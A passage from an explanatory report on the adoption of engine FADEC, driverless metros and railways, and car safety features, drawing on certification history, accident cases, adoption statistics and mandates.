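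Beattie reports that by October 1983 these units had run for 130,000 engine hours, and similar ones on the F100 had passed 1.5 million. Pratt & Whitney had also logged 300,000 hours in a reliability trial of electronic units on Boeing 727s. Briggs and Opdenbrouw (1984), in *Introduction Into Commercial Service for Electronic Controls Used on Large Turbofan Engines*, judged the first two years of airline service a success that had proved engine-mounted digital electronics feasible. This early record showed that electronics could survive on a hot, vibrating engine, but hours in service do not give a failure rate. A mechanical control was also still metering the fuel on these engines, so the record could not show that airlines could do without it.

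### The PW2037 and the FAA's rule

On the PW2037, Pratt & Whitney replaced the mechanical control with two computer channels and duplicated every input and output. The company finished the electronic design in 1981, and the FAA approved the engine in 1983. Kuhlberg, Newirth and colleagues (1984) also report in *Integration of the PW2037 Engine Electronic Control System in the Boeing 757* that the control shared data with the aircraft's digital systems, which gave mechanics far more information about faults.

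The F-15 laboratory test gives a rough idea of what the second channel was worth, because the two controls used the same component technology. Suppose that each channel fails once in 1,390 hours, that failures are independent, and that mechanics repair a failed channel before the next flight. On a five-hour flight, one particular channel fails with probability

5 / 1,390 ≈ 0.0036

and both channels of one engine fail with probability

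0.0036² ≈ 0.000013

or about once in 77,000 flights. That is 2.6 failures per million engine hours, slightly better than the Proteus. A twin-engined aircraft would lose both engines this way about once in six billion flights. In practice airlines may fly for a limited time with one channel out of action, so the real figures would be worse, although production units should also fail less often than the prototypes did.

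The FAA approved the PW2037 without a rule written for electronic engine controls. It had proposed one in 1980 but withdrew it after extensive comments. It held a conference in 1984 and proposed another rule in 1985. The final rule took effect in August 1993, almost ten years after the PW2037's approval. In the meantime, the agency set requirements engine by engine, using general regulations and industry documents.

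An electronic control only had to be at least as reliable as the hydromechanical control it replaced. The FAA repeated this principle in its guidance for the new rule, *Compliance Criteria for 14 CFR §33.28, Aircraft Engines* (2001). The guidance defines a loss of thrust control on an airliner engine as an inability to set and hold thrust anywhere between flight idle and 90% of the maximum. Regulators came to accept about ten such losses per million engine hours, which is 10,000 times the rate they allow for catastrophic failures (one per billion hours).

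| Stage | Year | Years since the F-111E flights |
|---|---|---|
| Digital control on a ground-test engine | 1968 | – |
| Full-authority digital control in flight (F-111E) | 1975 or 1976 | 0 |
| Supervisory unit in service on the 767 | 1982 | 6–7 |
| PW2037 approval | 1983 | 7–8 |
| PW2037 in service on the 757 | 1984 | 8–9 |
| Electronic control in most new engine projects | by 1993 | 17–18 |

The last row includes supervisory controls and counts designs seeking approval, not engines built, so it comes earlier than half of new production would.

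### Business jets, helicopters and piston engines

FADEC then spread to other large engines, including those of the Airbus A320 and the Boeing 747-400 in the late 1980s. *Full Authority Digital Electronic Control of Pratt and Whitney 305 Turbofan Engine* (Solomon, 1991) describes its use on a business-jet engine. The makers of smaller engines objected that the FAA had derived its reliability standard from the record of hydromechanical controls on large airliners. They wanted a standard based on the controls used in their own kinds of aircraft, and the FAA agreed the argument was valid.

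Helicopter engines followed at different times. Colt Industries (1976) designed and tested a full-authority electronic control for them under a US Army contract, and some civil helicopters had FADEC in the 1990s. The PT6, a family of small turbine engines in production since the 1960s, did not get FADEC until the 2010s. Pratt & Whitney Canada's *Advanced FADEC System Helps P&WC’s PW210 and PTC-67E Engines Deliver More Power* (2016) identifies the version for the Airbus H175 helicopter as the first PT6 to have it.

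Piston engines are further behind. The FAA did not issue specific guidance for their electronic controls until *Guidance Material for 14 CFR 33.28, Reciprocating Engine* (2003). Three years later, it still needed special conditions to approve a FADEC diesel in a four-seat Piper (FAA, *Special Conditions*, 2006). Many new light aircraft still have mechanical fuel systems and magnetos to fire the spark plugs.

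Some military engines also got digital control late. FlightGlobal reported in the 1990s that Rolls-Royce and Hamilton Standard were developing a FADEC to replace the hydromechanical fuel systems on two single-engined aircraft, the Harrier II and the T-45 trainer, and hoped to have it ready by late 1998.

BAE Systems' *Engine controls take flight to a cleaner future* reports that the company's engine controls are on more than 30,000 aircraft and have accumulated 1.5 billion flight hours since the early 1990s.

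### Faults that affect several engines

The calculation for the 757 assumed independent failures. Shared software breaks that assumption, as it does in fly-by-wire, and both channels of every engine normally run the same program. Manufacturers therefore usually develop airliner FADEC software to design assurance level A, even though the aircraft could survive the loss of one engine. The extra engines lowered the reliability required of each control's hardware but not the standard for its software.

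Electrical power is another shared weakness. In March 2007, the pilot of a twin-engined Diamond DA42 in Germany started the engines from an external supply because the battery was flat. When he raised the landing gear after take-off, the motor drew so much current that the voltage dropped, both engine controls reset and both engines stopped. He survived the forced landing. Airliner engines avoid this by driving small generators that power their controls.

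The worst accident of this kind happened at Seville in May 2015, on a test flight of a new Airbus A400M military transport. Three of its four engines stopped responding properly to the pilots' commands soon after take-off, and four of the six people on board died. Workers had installed the engine control software incorrectly during final assembly, leaving those three engines without the data needed to interpret their torque sensors. The redundant channels did not help because they all lacked the same data.

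The new FADEC on the Royal Air Force's Chinook helicopters caused a longer dispute. During a ground test in 1989, a fault in the system let an engine overspeed, which badly damaged the helicopter. In 1993 a contractor reviewing the software stopped after finding 486 anomalies in 18% of the code. A Chinook with this system crashed in Scotland in June 1994, killing all 29 people on board. No inquiry established that the engine control was to blame, and the cause remains disputed.

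### Why FADEC spread sooner than fly-by-wire

Pratt & Whitney's designs are good evidence that the number of engines mattered. The company relied on two electronic channels for the twin-engined 757. For the F100, which also had to power the single-engined F-16, it used one channel and kept a simple hydromechanical backup. Beattie attributes the backup to the reliability that single-engined aircraft require. But spare engines were not enough to secure electronic control, since the Air Force gave up the vacuum-tube controls on the eight-engined B-52. The slow spread of electronic control among light aircraft also fits the explanation, but small sales and cheap existing controls could explain it equally well.

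The gradual increase in authority is a less convincing cause. Pratt & Whitney had completed the PW2037's electronic design in 1981, a year before its supervisory unit first flew with airline passengers. Airline experience with that unit could have reassured the FAA in 1983, but it cannot have prompted the design. The 1.5 million hours on fighters may have had more influence, since many of them came earlier. The Britannia had also gone straight to full authority in 1957, with an analogue system.

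Savings gave airlines a reason to want the technology. The FAA traces the research programmes of the mid-1970s to the need for more efficient engines after the 1973 oil crisis. But maintenance savings were still a forecast when the PW2037 won approval. Putnam warned at about that time that nobody could truly assess them until manufacturers had built the controls in quantity and operators had used them for years. Oil prices collapsed in 1986, but manufacturers kept adopting FADEC.

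An engine has its own type certificate, so manufacturers can introduce a new control with a new engine instead of waiting for a new aircraft, a factor the usual explanation omits. The generation of the Boeing 737 that entered service around the start of 1998 had new engines with FADEC but kept its control cables. The Air Force likewise fitted digitally controlled engines to F-15s and F-16s it already owned. Fly-by-wire could not spread this way because its benefits came mainly with a new airframe.

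With FADEC, engineers replaced the device that calculated the fuel flow but kept much of the control law. In 2015, Lutambo and colleagues found that many systems still followed the same main strategy as the first hydromechanical controls. In the late 1970s, NASA and the Air Force safely ran an F100 with a more ambitious law that coordinated all the engine's fuel, vane and nozzle settings, but Garg writes that the gain in performance did not justify the complexity. NASA later tested software on the same engine that could replace a failed sensor's reading with an estimate from a mathematical model. By 2013, manufacturers had adopted only parts of this software because the full version needed too much computing power and was difficult to certify.

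## Driverless trains: forty years of adoption data

A train can respond to almost any failure by stopping, which an aircraft in flight cannot do. It also follows its rails, so a controller only has to set its speed. Passengers have ridden trains with no staff on board since 1981, seven years before the first fly-by-wire airliner entered service. But by the end of 2023, such trains ran on only 11% of the world's metro length, and they remain rare on ordinary railways.

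Engineers write the control laws of these trains by hand. The hardest part of a driver's job to automate is watching the track ahead, and metro builders avoided the need for this by keeping people and vehicles off the track. Ordinary railways mostly can't do that, so their engineers have begun to try neural networks to detect obstacles.

### How a metro runs without a driver

The railway industry divides automation into grades. The table follows the *World Report on Metro Automation 2018* by UITP, the international association of public transport.

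| Grade | Starting and stopping | Closing the doors | Dealing with disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoA1 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| GoA2 | Automatic, with a driver in the cab | Driver | Driver |
| GoA3 | Automatic | Attendant on board | Attendant on board |
| GoA4 | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |

London's Victoria line has run at roughly GoA2 since it opened in 1968. The driver closes the doors and presses two buttons, and the train runs automatically to the next station.

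Two separate systems do the driver's work between stations. Automatic train operation (ATO) accelerates and brakes the train to keep to the timetable. Automatic train protection (ATP) checks that the train can still stop in time. A train moving at speed *v* and braking at a steady rate *a* needs a distance of

*d* = *v*² / 2*a*

A train travelling at 80 km/h (22 metres per second) and braking at 1 metre per second squared needs about 250 metres to stop. If the train ahead is 300 metres away and automatic train protection (ATP) keeps a margin of 50 metres, 80 km/h is the highest speed ATP allows. If automatic train operation (ATO) commands a higher speed, ATP applies the brakes.

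A fault in automatic train operation (ATO) may make a train late or uncomfortable, but automatic train protection (ATP) should still keep it from hitting the train in front. Suppliers can therefore concentrate their strictest safety evidence on ATP. In principle, a learned controller could replace ATO with ATP still in place.

ATP needs the positions of other trains. Older signalling divides the track into blocks and detects a train in each block through an electrical circuit in the rails. With communications-based train control (CBTC), each train calculates its own position and reports it by radio, and a trackside computer sends the train behind a limit on how far it may go. Trains can then run closer together, because the protected zone moves with the train instead of covering a whole block. According to UITP, 72% of the world's driverless metro length used CBTC at the end of 2018.

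The other main danger is people on the track. Driverless metros run in tunnels, on viaducts or behind fences. In 2018, 77% of their stations had platform-edge doors that open only when a train is stopped there. Most of the other stations relied on sensors that detect an intruder and stop the trains.

A crash in Washington, D.C., in 2009 showed how much ATO depends on the signalling that keeps trains apart. The signalling failed to detect a stationary train, and a train running under ATO hit it, killing nine people. Federal investigators blamed a maintenance problem in the signalling, according to Fortune's *The transit world is where innovation goes to die* (2026). The operator switched off ATO anyway and did not restore it until 2024 and 2025. Its chief executive says that ATO had nothing to do with the crash, but that the crash "paralyzed" plans for automation for many years. The early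 A320 accidents had no comparable effect on fly-by-wire. Washington could easily go back to driving by hand, whereas Airbus could not have put cables back into the A320 without redesigning it.

### Growth since 1981

Kobe in Japan opened the first driverless metro line in 1981, and Lille in France followed in 1983, both with small trains. Thirteen cities had a driverless line by 2000 and sixty by 2023, according to UITP's *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025). The lengths in the table below come from the same report. The last column divides the growth in driverless length since the row above by the growth in all metro length. This approximates the driverless share of newly opened metro, but is slightly too high because some of the driverless growth came from converted lines.

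| End of year | Driverless metro (km) | All metro (km) | Driverless share | Driverless share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 205 | – | – | – |
| 2010 | 497 | 9,512 | 5.2% | – |
| 2013 | 662 | 10,922 | 6.1% | 12% |
| 2018 | 953 | 14,623 | 6.5% | 8% |
| 2020 | 1,277 | 17,292 | 7.4% | 12% |
| 2023 | 2,279 | 20,453 | 11.1% | 32% |

Between 2013 and 2018, the length of driverless metro lines grew by 44%, but their share of the world's metro length hardly changed because cities were opening conventional lines almost as fast. Driverless lines gained share after 2020. Forty-two years after the first driverless service, they made up about 32% of new metro length and 11% of all metro length. Fly-by-wire took only 15 years from its first airline service to reach half of new Airbus and Boeing aircraft.

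Safety authorities in several countries had accepted unattended trains by the mid-1980s, so slow approval cannot explain why, for most of the period, cities that could have built driverless lines chose conventional ones. Part of the reason may be that the early systems were small. By 2018, three quarters of the total length of driverless lines carried medium-sized or large trains, so a city planning a busy line had more examples to copy.

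### Forecasts and conflicting counts

In 2016, International Railway Journal reported that UITP expected about 2,200 km of driverless metro by 2025. The total passed that level in 2023.

UITP's 2019 forecast was more optimistic and less accurate. It counted 1,026 km at the end of 2018, a figure it later lowered to 953 km, and expected the total to triple by 2023, which would have meant about 3,100 km, with most of the growth in China. The actual total was 2,279 km. UITP had added up confirmed projects using their planned opening dates, which often slip, and the pandemic probably delayed some openings as well. UITP also expected driverless lines to rise from 10% of the metro length in planning and construction to 48% by 2022. Their 32% share of growth in 2021–2023 suggests that this forecast was also too high, although the two measures are not quite the same.

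A lower count for 2023 understates adoption. Trackopedia's *Automated metro lines could double in length by 2030* cites a study by UITP and the consultancy Roland Berger that puts driverless metro in 2023 at 1,686 km, or 9% of all metro length. That implies a total of about 18,700 km. UITP's own total was 20,453 km at the end of 2023 and 18,447 km at the end of 2021, when 1,720 km was driverless. The study therefore probably used data about two years old, though a difference in which lines count as metros could also explain some of the gap.

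The same study found about 50 driverless projects under way, totalling 1,751 km, according to Rollingstock World. Adding these to the 1,686 km gave a forecast of more than 3,400 km by 2030, which now looks low. Riyadh alone has since opened six lines totalling 176 km, according to Gulf News' *World's top 15 longest driverless Metros (as of 2025)*. China had 1,925 km of urban rail running at GoA4 on 30 June 2026, according to figures from the country's urban rail association cited in 毛 and 包's Xinhua report *越来越多中国城市应用全自动无人驾驶地铁* (2026).

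The regional figures in *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro*, by RATP Dev, the international arm of the Paris metro's operator, add up to about 1,375 km outside China in 2025. Adding the separate count for China gives 3,300 km, so UITP's 2019 forecast may have been right about the length but two or three years off on the date. This total is rough, because RATP Dev counts only 1,000 km in China, and a year of building cannot explain so large a difference between the two Chinese figures. Anyone fitting a growth curve to these data has to first decide which lines to count.

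### New lines and conversions

A city building a new line can order driverless trains, signalling and platform doors together and test them before the first passenger arrives. On an existing line, the operator has to replace the signalling, modify or replace the trains and protect the platforms, usually while keeping the service running. UITP expected conversions to supply only 7% of the growth it projected in 2019. It also thought an operator could recover the cost within a decade by converting a line when its trains and signalling were due for replacement.

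Nuremberg was the first city to show that trains with and without drivers could run on the same track. In 2008 it opened a driverless line, the U3, which shared part of its route with the older U2. Mixed operation continued until the operator finished converting the U2 about a year and a half later. The operator used sensors to detect people on the track instead of installing platform doors.

Paris finished converting Line 1, its oldest metro line and one of its busiest, to driverless operation by the end of 2012. Workers fitted the platform doors mostly at night, and for about a year driverless trains ran among trains with drivers. Slides from the Florence School of Regulation (2016) list the advantages: trains as little as 85 seconds apart, 30% more capacity, and extra trains at short notice when a concert ends. The slides argue for automation and do not separate the effect of removing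 the driver from that of new trains and signalling.

An operator can also build a line for GoA4 and start running it at that grade years later. Wikipedia's *List of driverless train systems* records that Shanghai's Line 10 opened in 2010 at lower grades of automation and moved to GoA4 in 2020.

Conversions matter because metro lines almost never close. Airlines replace old airliners with new types, but a metro tunnel from 1900 stays in use and only its equipment changes. At the end of 2023, about 18,200 km of metro still ran with staff on board. If every line opened after that were driverless and no old line were converted, driverless metro would need another 15,900 km to match that length, which would take 15 years at the recent pace of about 1,050 km of new metro a year. If only a third of new metro were driverless, as in 2021–2023, driverless metro would never catch up without conversions.

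### China's building programme

More than two thirds of the metro length that opened worldwide between 2010 and 2023 is in mainland China. The country's share of the world's cities with a driverless line rose from 2% in 2012 to 24% in 2023.

China could have made its new metro lines driverless, but until the late 2010s its cities built almost all of them as conventional lines. According to UITP, the government helped change this by making CBTC compulsory for new metro signalling, reserving radio frequencies for it, and commissioning a group of universities to write common specifications so that domestic suppliers could compete with one another. The first driverless line with Chinese technology, Beijing's Yanfang line, opened in December 2017. By then, five Chinese companies were selling CBTC for trains with drivers, and cities were planning another 37 driverless lines for the next five years.

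By June 2026, China had 71 fully automatic lines in 25 cities, though a few of them were below GoA4. Tianjin opened its first GoA4 line in November. A trade association official told 毛 and 包 that full automation allows shorter intervals between trains and frees staff for maintenance and safety work. Even so, fully automatic lines made up only 15.6% of the country's urban rail length, because its cities had opened thousands of kilometres of conventional line before the policy took effect.

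The United States has the world's second-longest metro network, at 1,359 km, but has had few opportunities to open new driverless lines, because all of North America added only 134 km of metro between 2010 and 2023. Honolulu's new line is driverless, and Los Angeles is planning another. Washington is considering full automation of an existing line, which would take years.

### Drivers and their unions

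Unions have reason to resist driverless trains because labour savings are a large part of the financial case. They have more to lose when an existing line is converted than when a new one opens, since a new line has no drivers to displace. Union resistance could explain why few lines have been converted, but the technical difficulty of conversion could explain it equally well.

Comparing countries does not suggest that unions decide whether trains become driverless. French transport unions strike often, yet France had one of the first driverless lines and in 2023 had the third-longest driverless network, after China and South Korea. When Paris converted Line 1, the operator moved the drivers to other lines and jobs. In 2021, the UK government made work on driverless trains a condition of emergency funding for London's public transport. The unions objected, and no Underground line has since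 become driverless. But London's narrow, old tunnels would also make conversion exceptionally expensive, so it is unclear how much the unions' opposition mattered.

*Autonomous rail transport* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), reports that many of the railway staff its researchers asked fear their jobs would become less independent and less varied. The researchers identified more than 100 tasks that drivers and on-board crew now perform, all of which would have to be automated or given to other staff. Some of these tasks appear in no rulebook, and the researchers learned of them only from staff. Passengers were less worried. In a survey of more than 1,500 people, over half said they would not mind driverless commuter trains in their area and more than one in five would prefer them, although support was lower for regional and long-distance trains. Many wanted to know who would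 help them in a breakdown.

A shortage of drivers may make automation easier to negotiate. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe.trAIn* cites studies forecasting that Germany will have far fewer drivers than its railways need in the coming years. Bahnblogstelle's *Hochbahn erwartet Mitte der 30er-Jahre geringeren Fahrerbedarf* (2026) reports that Hamburg's metro operator expects to need fewer drivers only from the mid-2030s, leaving time for many current drivers to retire.

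### Why main lines are harder

Trees fall on main lines, people and animals walk onto them, and cars cross them at level crossings. At 160 km/h, a train that brakes at 0.7 metres per second squared needs about 1,400 metres to stop. A detector would have to recognise a person at that distance, at night, in rain and round bends. At 40 km/h the train needs less than 90 metres, so developers are starting with slow movements in depots and sidings.

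A train at full speed cannot stop in time for most obstacles, whether a human or an automatic system is driving. A regulator therefore has to decide whether an automatic system must match a human driver or do much better. Matching a driver is hard to test because nobody has good figures for how often drivers notice obstacles, and the stricter standard may be physically impossible to meet on a fast line. Metro authorities avoided this question by enclosing the track to keep obstacles out.

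Automation is also harder to coordinate on mixed-traffic lines, where freight trains, commuter trains and expresses from several companies may have different brakes and equipment. A metro operator can buy trains and signalling as one package, while a national railway has to agree on a standard and then equip thousands of vehicles. Since 2023, European rules have included a common specification for automatic driving on main lines, but only at GoA2, with a driver in the cab.

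Copenhagen's suburban railway, the S-bane, has 170 km of open track like a main line, but a single passenger operator, DSB, like a metro. According to Siemens Mobility's *Siemens and Stadler consortium to deliver fully automated trains for S-Bane Copenhagen* (2026), automatic operation is due to begin in 2030 and full automation in 2033. The order for at least 226 trains is worth around three billion euros, and deliveries will continue until 2040. DSB considers platform doors too expensive and disruptive for the whole network and wants sensors on the platforms to detect people on the track. This is one of the main safety functions, and DSB has set its timetable without a finished product for it. It told Railway Gazette International (2026) that the technology was not readily available on the market.

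### Rio Tinto's ore trains

The mining company Rio Tinto already runs driverless trains on an open railway. Its AutoHaul system carries iron ore across the Pilbara region of Western Australia on a network of about 1,700 km. safe.trAIn (2025), a presentation from a German research project, classes it as automatic train operation (ATO) working over the European Train Control System (ETCS), which provides the train protection. Rio Tinto installed cameras and sensors at the line's level crossings, and controllers in Perth, some 1,500 km away, supervise the trains.

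Rio Tinto committed most of the money for its driverless ore trains in 2012 and hoped to finish by 2015. It made the first run with nobody on board in October 2017. Australia's rail safety regulator approved the system in May 2018, and the first driverless delivery of ore followed in July. In May 2024 one of the trains ran into stationary wagons and derailed, but nobody was hurt.

The project's special conditions limit what other railways can learn from it. Rio Tinto owns the mines, the track and the trains, so it had no other operator to persuade. The trains carry no passengers and cross a region where few people live. Drivers are also expensive to relieve because they travel hours into the desert to start a shift, so automation saves more than it would on a suburban line. Even with these advantages, the company took six years to go from funding to approval, twice as long as it had planned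 for the whole project.

### Neural networks as lookouts

On a railway with open track, a neural network could detect obstacles using cameras and other sensors and report them to a conventional computer, which would apply the brakes. The network would be a sensor rather than a learned controller, but because lives would depend on it, an assessor would still have to decide how much evidence of its reliability is enough.

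Germany's safe.trAIn project worked on this question until March 2025, using a driverless regional train as its example. Reinel, Beier and colleagues (2025), in *Safe.trAIn*, explain that conventional automation cannot detect obstacles reliably enough and that no concrete standards or established development process existed for AI perception on trains. Zeller and Schnitzer, in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, describe the problem for the manufacturer Siemens, which needs a practical way to connect machine learning with the existing railway approval process.

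The project built a safety case as a diagram that links each claim to its evidence. It also developed a virtual test track for situations too rare or dangerous to stage, and a method for spotting objects unlike anything in the stated operating domain. Fraunhofer IKS led the work on the safety case and on one of two new German specifications. That specification sets out how to describe the operating domain for a railway, and the other defines basic terms. Germany's technical inspection bodies, the TÜVs, then assessed the concept. Their assessment supports the method but does not permit any train to run.

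CLEARSY (2026), a French company that makes railway safety systems, considers it very difficult or even impossible to turn a trained network into an algorithm that engineers can verify. It has proposed that the network instead produce an answer that a simple program can check, an idea from researchers at MIT. In its proof of concept, the network finds the rails in a camera image and sends their position to a safety controller, which also receives the image. The controller confirms that rails are visible at that position and have the right geometry, then calculates how far the track is clear. Assessors could concentrate on this controller, much as they now do on ATP. Anything that hides the rails, such as snow, would probably also stop the train.

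Unnecessary stops could make a perfectly safe detector useless. If a system examined ten images a second and reported a false obstacle once in a million images, each train would stop for nothing about every 28 hours, and a fleet of 200 trains would have about seven such stops an hour. Developers can reduce the number by requiring several images or different kinds of sensor to agree, but the system then reacts later or misses more real obstacles. Avoiding false alarms is one aim of a Siemens field test on Berlin's S-Bahn. The test also covers rain, fog, snow and dirt. Siemens expects the first automatic use to be at low speed, for example in depots.

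Other trials have stayed within similar limits. In the Netherlands, a train that parked itself automatically recognised buffer stops and other trains and consistently stayed at least the required 15 metres from them, according to Europe's Rail's *Results of automatically stabling* (2026). It slowed down when people were close to the platform edge. In Germany, the AutomatedTrain project has been equipping two prototype trains to move to and from sidings without passengers at up to 40 km/h, according to Digitale Schiene Deutschland. Signalling keeps them away from other trains, so the detector doesn't have to. In Zurich, Swiss Federal Railways and Siemens began a year-long trial on a suburban train in August 2025, but the system there assists the crew, according to Railway News' *SBB-Siemens* (2025).

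By December 2026, none of these projects had announced approval for a neural network to keep lookout in place of the driver on a passenger train. Judging by the trials, the most likely first use is moving empty trains slowly between stations and sidings. This would save some staff time but leave the 1,400-metre problem on the main line unsolved.

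## Car safety and driving functions: fleet data and government mandates

American insurers have estimated, year by year, how many cars on the road have each new safety feature. Most features have taken about 20 years to go from first sale to being in half of all registered vehicles, including those that the government made compulsory along the way. Functions that take over the driving are newer. In 2021 Germany approved the first car allowed to drive itself in traffic jams under an international regulation. By 2026 both German carmakers that sold such a system were dropping it.

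Most car safety functions do not use learned controllers. Electronic stability control compares the driver's steering with the way the car is turning, and brakes individual wheels to correct a skid. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) uses cameras or radar to estimate how soon the car will hit something, and brakes if the driver has not. Engineers generally write these control laws by hand. Many AEB systems use a neural network to recognise vehicles and pedestrians in the camera image, but the network serves as a sensor rather than a controller.

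### How insurers estimate a feature's share

The main figures come from *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) by the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which insurers fund. HLDI records whether a feature was standard, optional or unavailable on each model in each model year. It combines this information with registration records from the data company S&P Global, which show how many of each model are on the road.

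In 2023 AEB was standard on 20.6% of registered vehicles and optional on another 15.7%, so HLDI counts it as "available" on 36.3%. Using vehicle identification numbers from 13 manufacturers, HLDI estimated that 27.5% of vehicles actually had AEB, which means that fewer than half of the buyers who could have chosen it as an option did so.

For its forecasts, HLDI assumes that new registrations will grow by 0.7% a year and that cars of each age will leave the road at their average rate over the past 30 years, which it lowers slightly because cars are lasting longer. It then fits a curve to each feature's share of the fleet so far and extends it. The curve flattens as it nears 100%, so the date when a feature will reach 95% is much less certain than the date when it will reach 50%.

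### Stability control, airbags, cameras and emergency braking

Stability control first appeared in the 1995 model year. Automotive Fleet's *Study Says Automotive Safety Technologies Take Average of 30 Years* (2012) reports HLDI's early estimate that it took 16 years to become available on 25% of registered vehicles, and would take 20 years to reach half and 34 to reach 95%. Counted from 1995, those years are 2011, 2015 and 2029.

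Later data fit the middle of that forecast better than its end. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability and prevalence of safety features on registered vehicles* (2020) puts the share at 69% in 2019, which is consistent with passing half around 2015. It was 75% in 2021, according to the institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2022), and 80% in 2023. But the forecast date for 95% has moved from 2029 to 2034, so the whole process is now expected to take 39 years instead of 34. This is probably partly because Americans are keeping their cars longer. The non-profit National Safety Council puts the average age of a passenger vehicle at 12.8 years, about 10% more than a decade earlier.

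Side airbags spread faster, taking ten years to become available on a quarter of registered vehicles and five more to reach half. Canadian Underwriter's *Advances in auto safety technology take 30 years to spread* (2012) reports that airbags protecting the head first appeared in 1998 models, were standard for drivers on 33% of models by 2005, and should reach 95% of vehicles in 2028. HLDI's 2020, 2022 and 2024 bulletins do not cover side airbags, so they cannot be used to check that forecast.

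The table gives HLDI's figures for three safety features and for adaptive cruise control with lane centring, which takes over part of the driving. The third column counts models, not cars sold. The fourth counts vehicles that have the feature, except for stability control, because HLDI could not tell how many buyers had chosen it.

| Feature | First model year | Standard on new models | Share of registered vehicles, 2023 | Forecast date for 95% |
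|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability control | 1995 | 23% in 2004, 100% in 2017 | 80% | 2034 |
| Rear cameras | 2002 | 10% in 2011, 98% in 2019 | 57% | 2040 |
| AEB | 2006 | 6% in 2015, 78% in 2023 | 28% | 2045 |
| Adaptive cruise control with lane centring | 2014 | 2% in 2017, 23% in 2023 | 5% | After 2050 |

Rear cameras reached half of registered vehicles in 2021 or 2022, about 20 years after they were first sold. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI) expects automatic emergency braking (AEB) to pass half in 2028, after 22 years. In its 2025 update, which the National Safety Council quotes, HLDI projects that 55% of registered vehicles will have AEB in 2029 and 78% will have rear cameras. Fly-by-wire took longer, reaching half of the Airbus and Boeing fleet 27 to 30 years after its first airline service.

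### From luxury option to standard equipment

Carmakers usually first sell a safety feature as an expensive option on luxury cars (*New Safety Tech Takes Decades to Hit Entire Car Market*, 2012). Early adoption rates are a poor guide to later ones. Nine years after each feature first went on sale, stability control was standard on 23% of new models, rear cameras on 10% and automatic emergency braking (AEB) on only 6%. AEB's share then rose by 72 percentage points in eight years.

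Automatic emergency braking (AEB) became standard on half of new models around 2019 or 2020, 13 or 14 years after it was first sold. It should take another eight or nine years to reach half of registered vehicles. The delay in reaching new models was therefore longer than the delay from old cars staying on the road, which people often blame for slow adoption.

### What a mandate adds

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued its stability control rule in April 2007. The rule required carmakers to fit the system to a rising share of their light vehicles from September 2008 and to all of them from 1 September 2011.

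How much time the mandate saved depends on what carmakers would have done without it. Stability control was standard on 10% of models in 2000 and 23% in 2004, a gain of about three percentage points a year. At that pace it would have reached every model in about 2028, so the mandate would have saved 17 years. But automatic emergency braking later gained nine points a year with no mandate in force. If stability control had spread at that rate after 2004, it would have reached every model by about 2013, and the mandate would have saved less than two years.

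A voluntary agreement did encourage carmakers to adopt AEB. Twenty of them promised NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), HLDI's parent organisation, to fit it to nearly all their vehicles by the production year starting in September 2022. Most of them did, but 12% of 2023 models did not offer it even as an option. A mandate has a clearer effect on these remaining models than on the overall pace of adoption.

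The US mandate for rear cameras took effect after buyers had been choosing them for years. Congress ordered a rule on rear visibility in 2008, NHTSA issued it in 2014, and cameras became compulsory on new vehicles in May 2018, but 63% of 2011 models already had a camera as standard or as an option. IIHS's *Automakers accelerate push to make vehicles safer* (2019) reports that rear cameras spread faster after the mandate was announced, as did automatic emergency braking (AEB) after the voluntary agreement was announced. Some of that acceleration might have happened anyway, since regulators tend to choose features that already work and are becoming cheaper.

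### Safety ratings

Carmakers often improve safety without a mandate because good ratings help sell cars. In 1995, IIHS introduced a crash test in which part of the car's front hits a barrier, and the share of tested vehicles with a good result rose by two percentage points a year. In a harder version introduced in 2012, in which only a quarter of the front hits the barrier, the share rose by six points a year. HLDI attributes the faster improvement to the growing importance of ratings in marketing, but engineers had also learned a great deal about crash protection between the two tests, which may explain part of it.

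Ratings are based on results, so carmakers may drop a technology they do not need for a good score. Headlights that turn with the steering were standard on fewer models in 2020 than in 2015. HLDI suggests this may be because cars with ordinary LED headlights could already earn the top rating.

The government's ratings have also been slow to change. NHTSA planned to add lane keeping, blind-spot systems and pedestrian AEB to its ratings programme from the 2026 model year, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* reports that NHTSA delayed the changes until the 2027 model year after carmakers asked for more time.

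### The emergency braking rule

In November 2021 Congress told the government to set minimum performance standards for crash-avoidance systems. In 2023 NHTSA proposed giving carmakers three years to comply. The final rule of May 2024 gave them five years (Claims Journal, 2024), with a deadline of 1 September 2029.

FMVSS 127 requires a car to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. The car must also brake automatically at speeds up to 90 mph when a collision with another vehicle is imminent (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026).

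The stopping-distance formula for trains, *d* = *v*² / 2*a*, shows why this is hard. At 62 mph a car travels about 28 metres per second. If it brakes very hard, at 9 metres per second squared, it needs

28² / (2 × 9) ≈ 44 metres

to stop, a distance it would otherwise cover in about 1.6 seconds. If the obstacle is stationary, the system has to decide at least that early. At that point an attentive driver might still be planning to steer round the obstacle, so a system that brakes soon enough to avoid every crash will sometimes brake for no good reason. Unexpected hard braking can itself cause a crash from behind.

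Carmakers petitioned NHTSA to reconsider the rule in June 2024. The agency made only small changes in November. The carmakers' trade association called the decision "disastrous" and sued in January 2025. The court paused the case the next month, after the new administration began reviewing the rule.

On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move the main deadline to 1 September 2031. Despite the title of NHTSA's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the proposal is still open for comment, and the 2029 date stands until the agency adopts a new rule. If it does, the deadline will fall almost ten years after the law. NHTSA's reason is that the technology has progressed less than expected. In preliminary tests, cars from the 2025 model year could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. Advocates for Highway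 and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that the group also found the decision odd, because the government is trying to speed up the approval of autonomous vehicles, which also rely on automatic braking.

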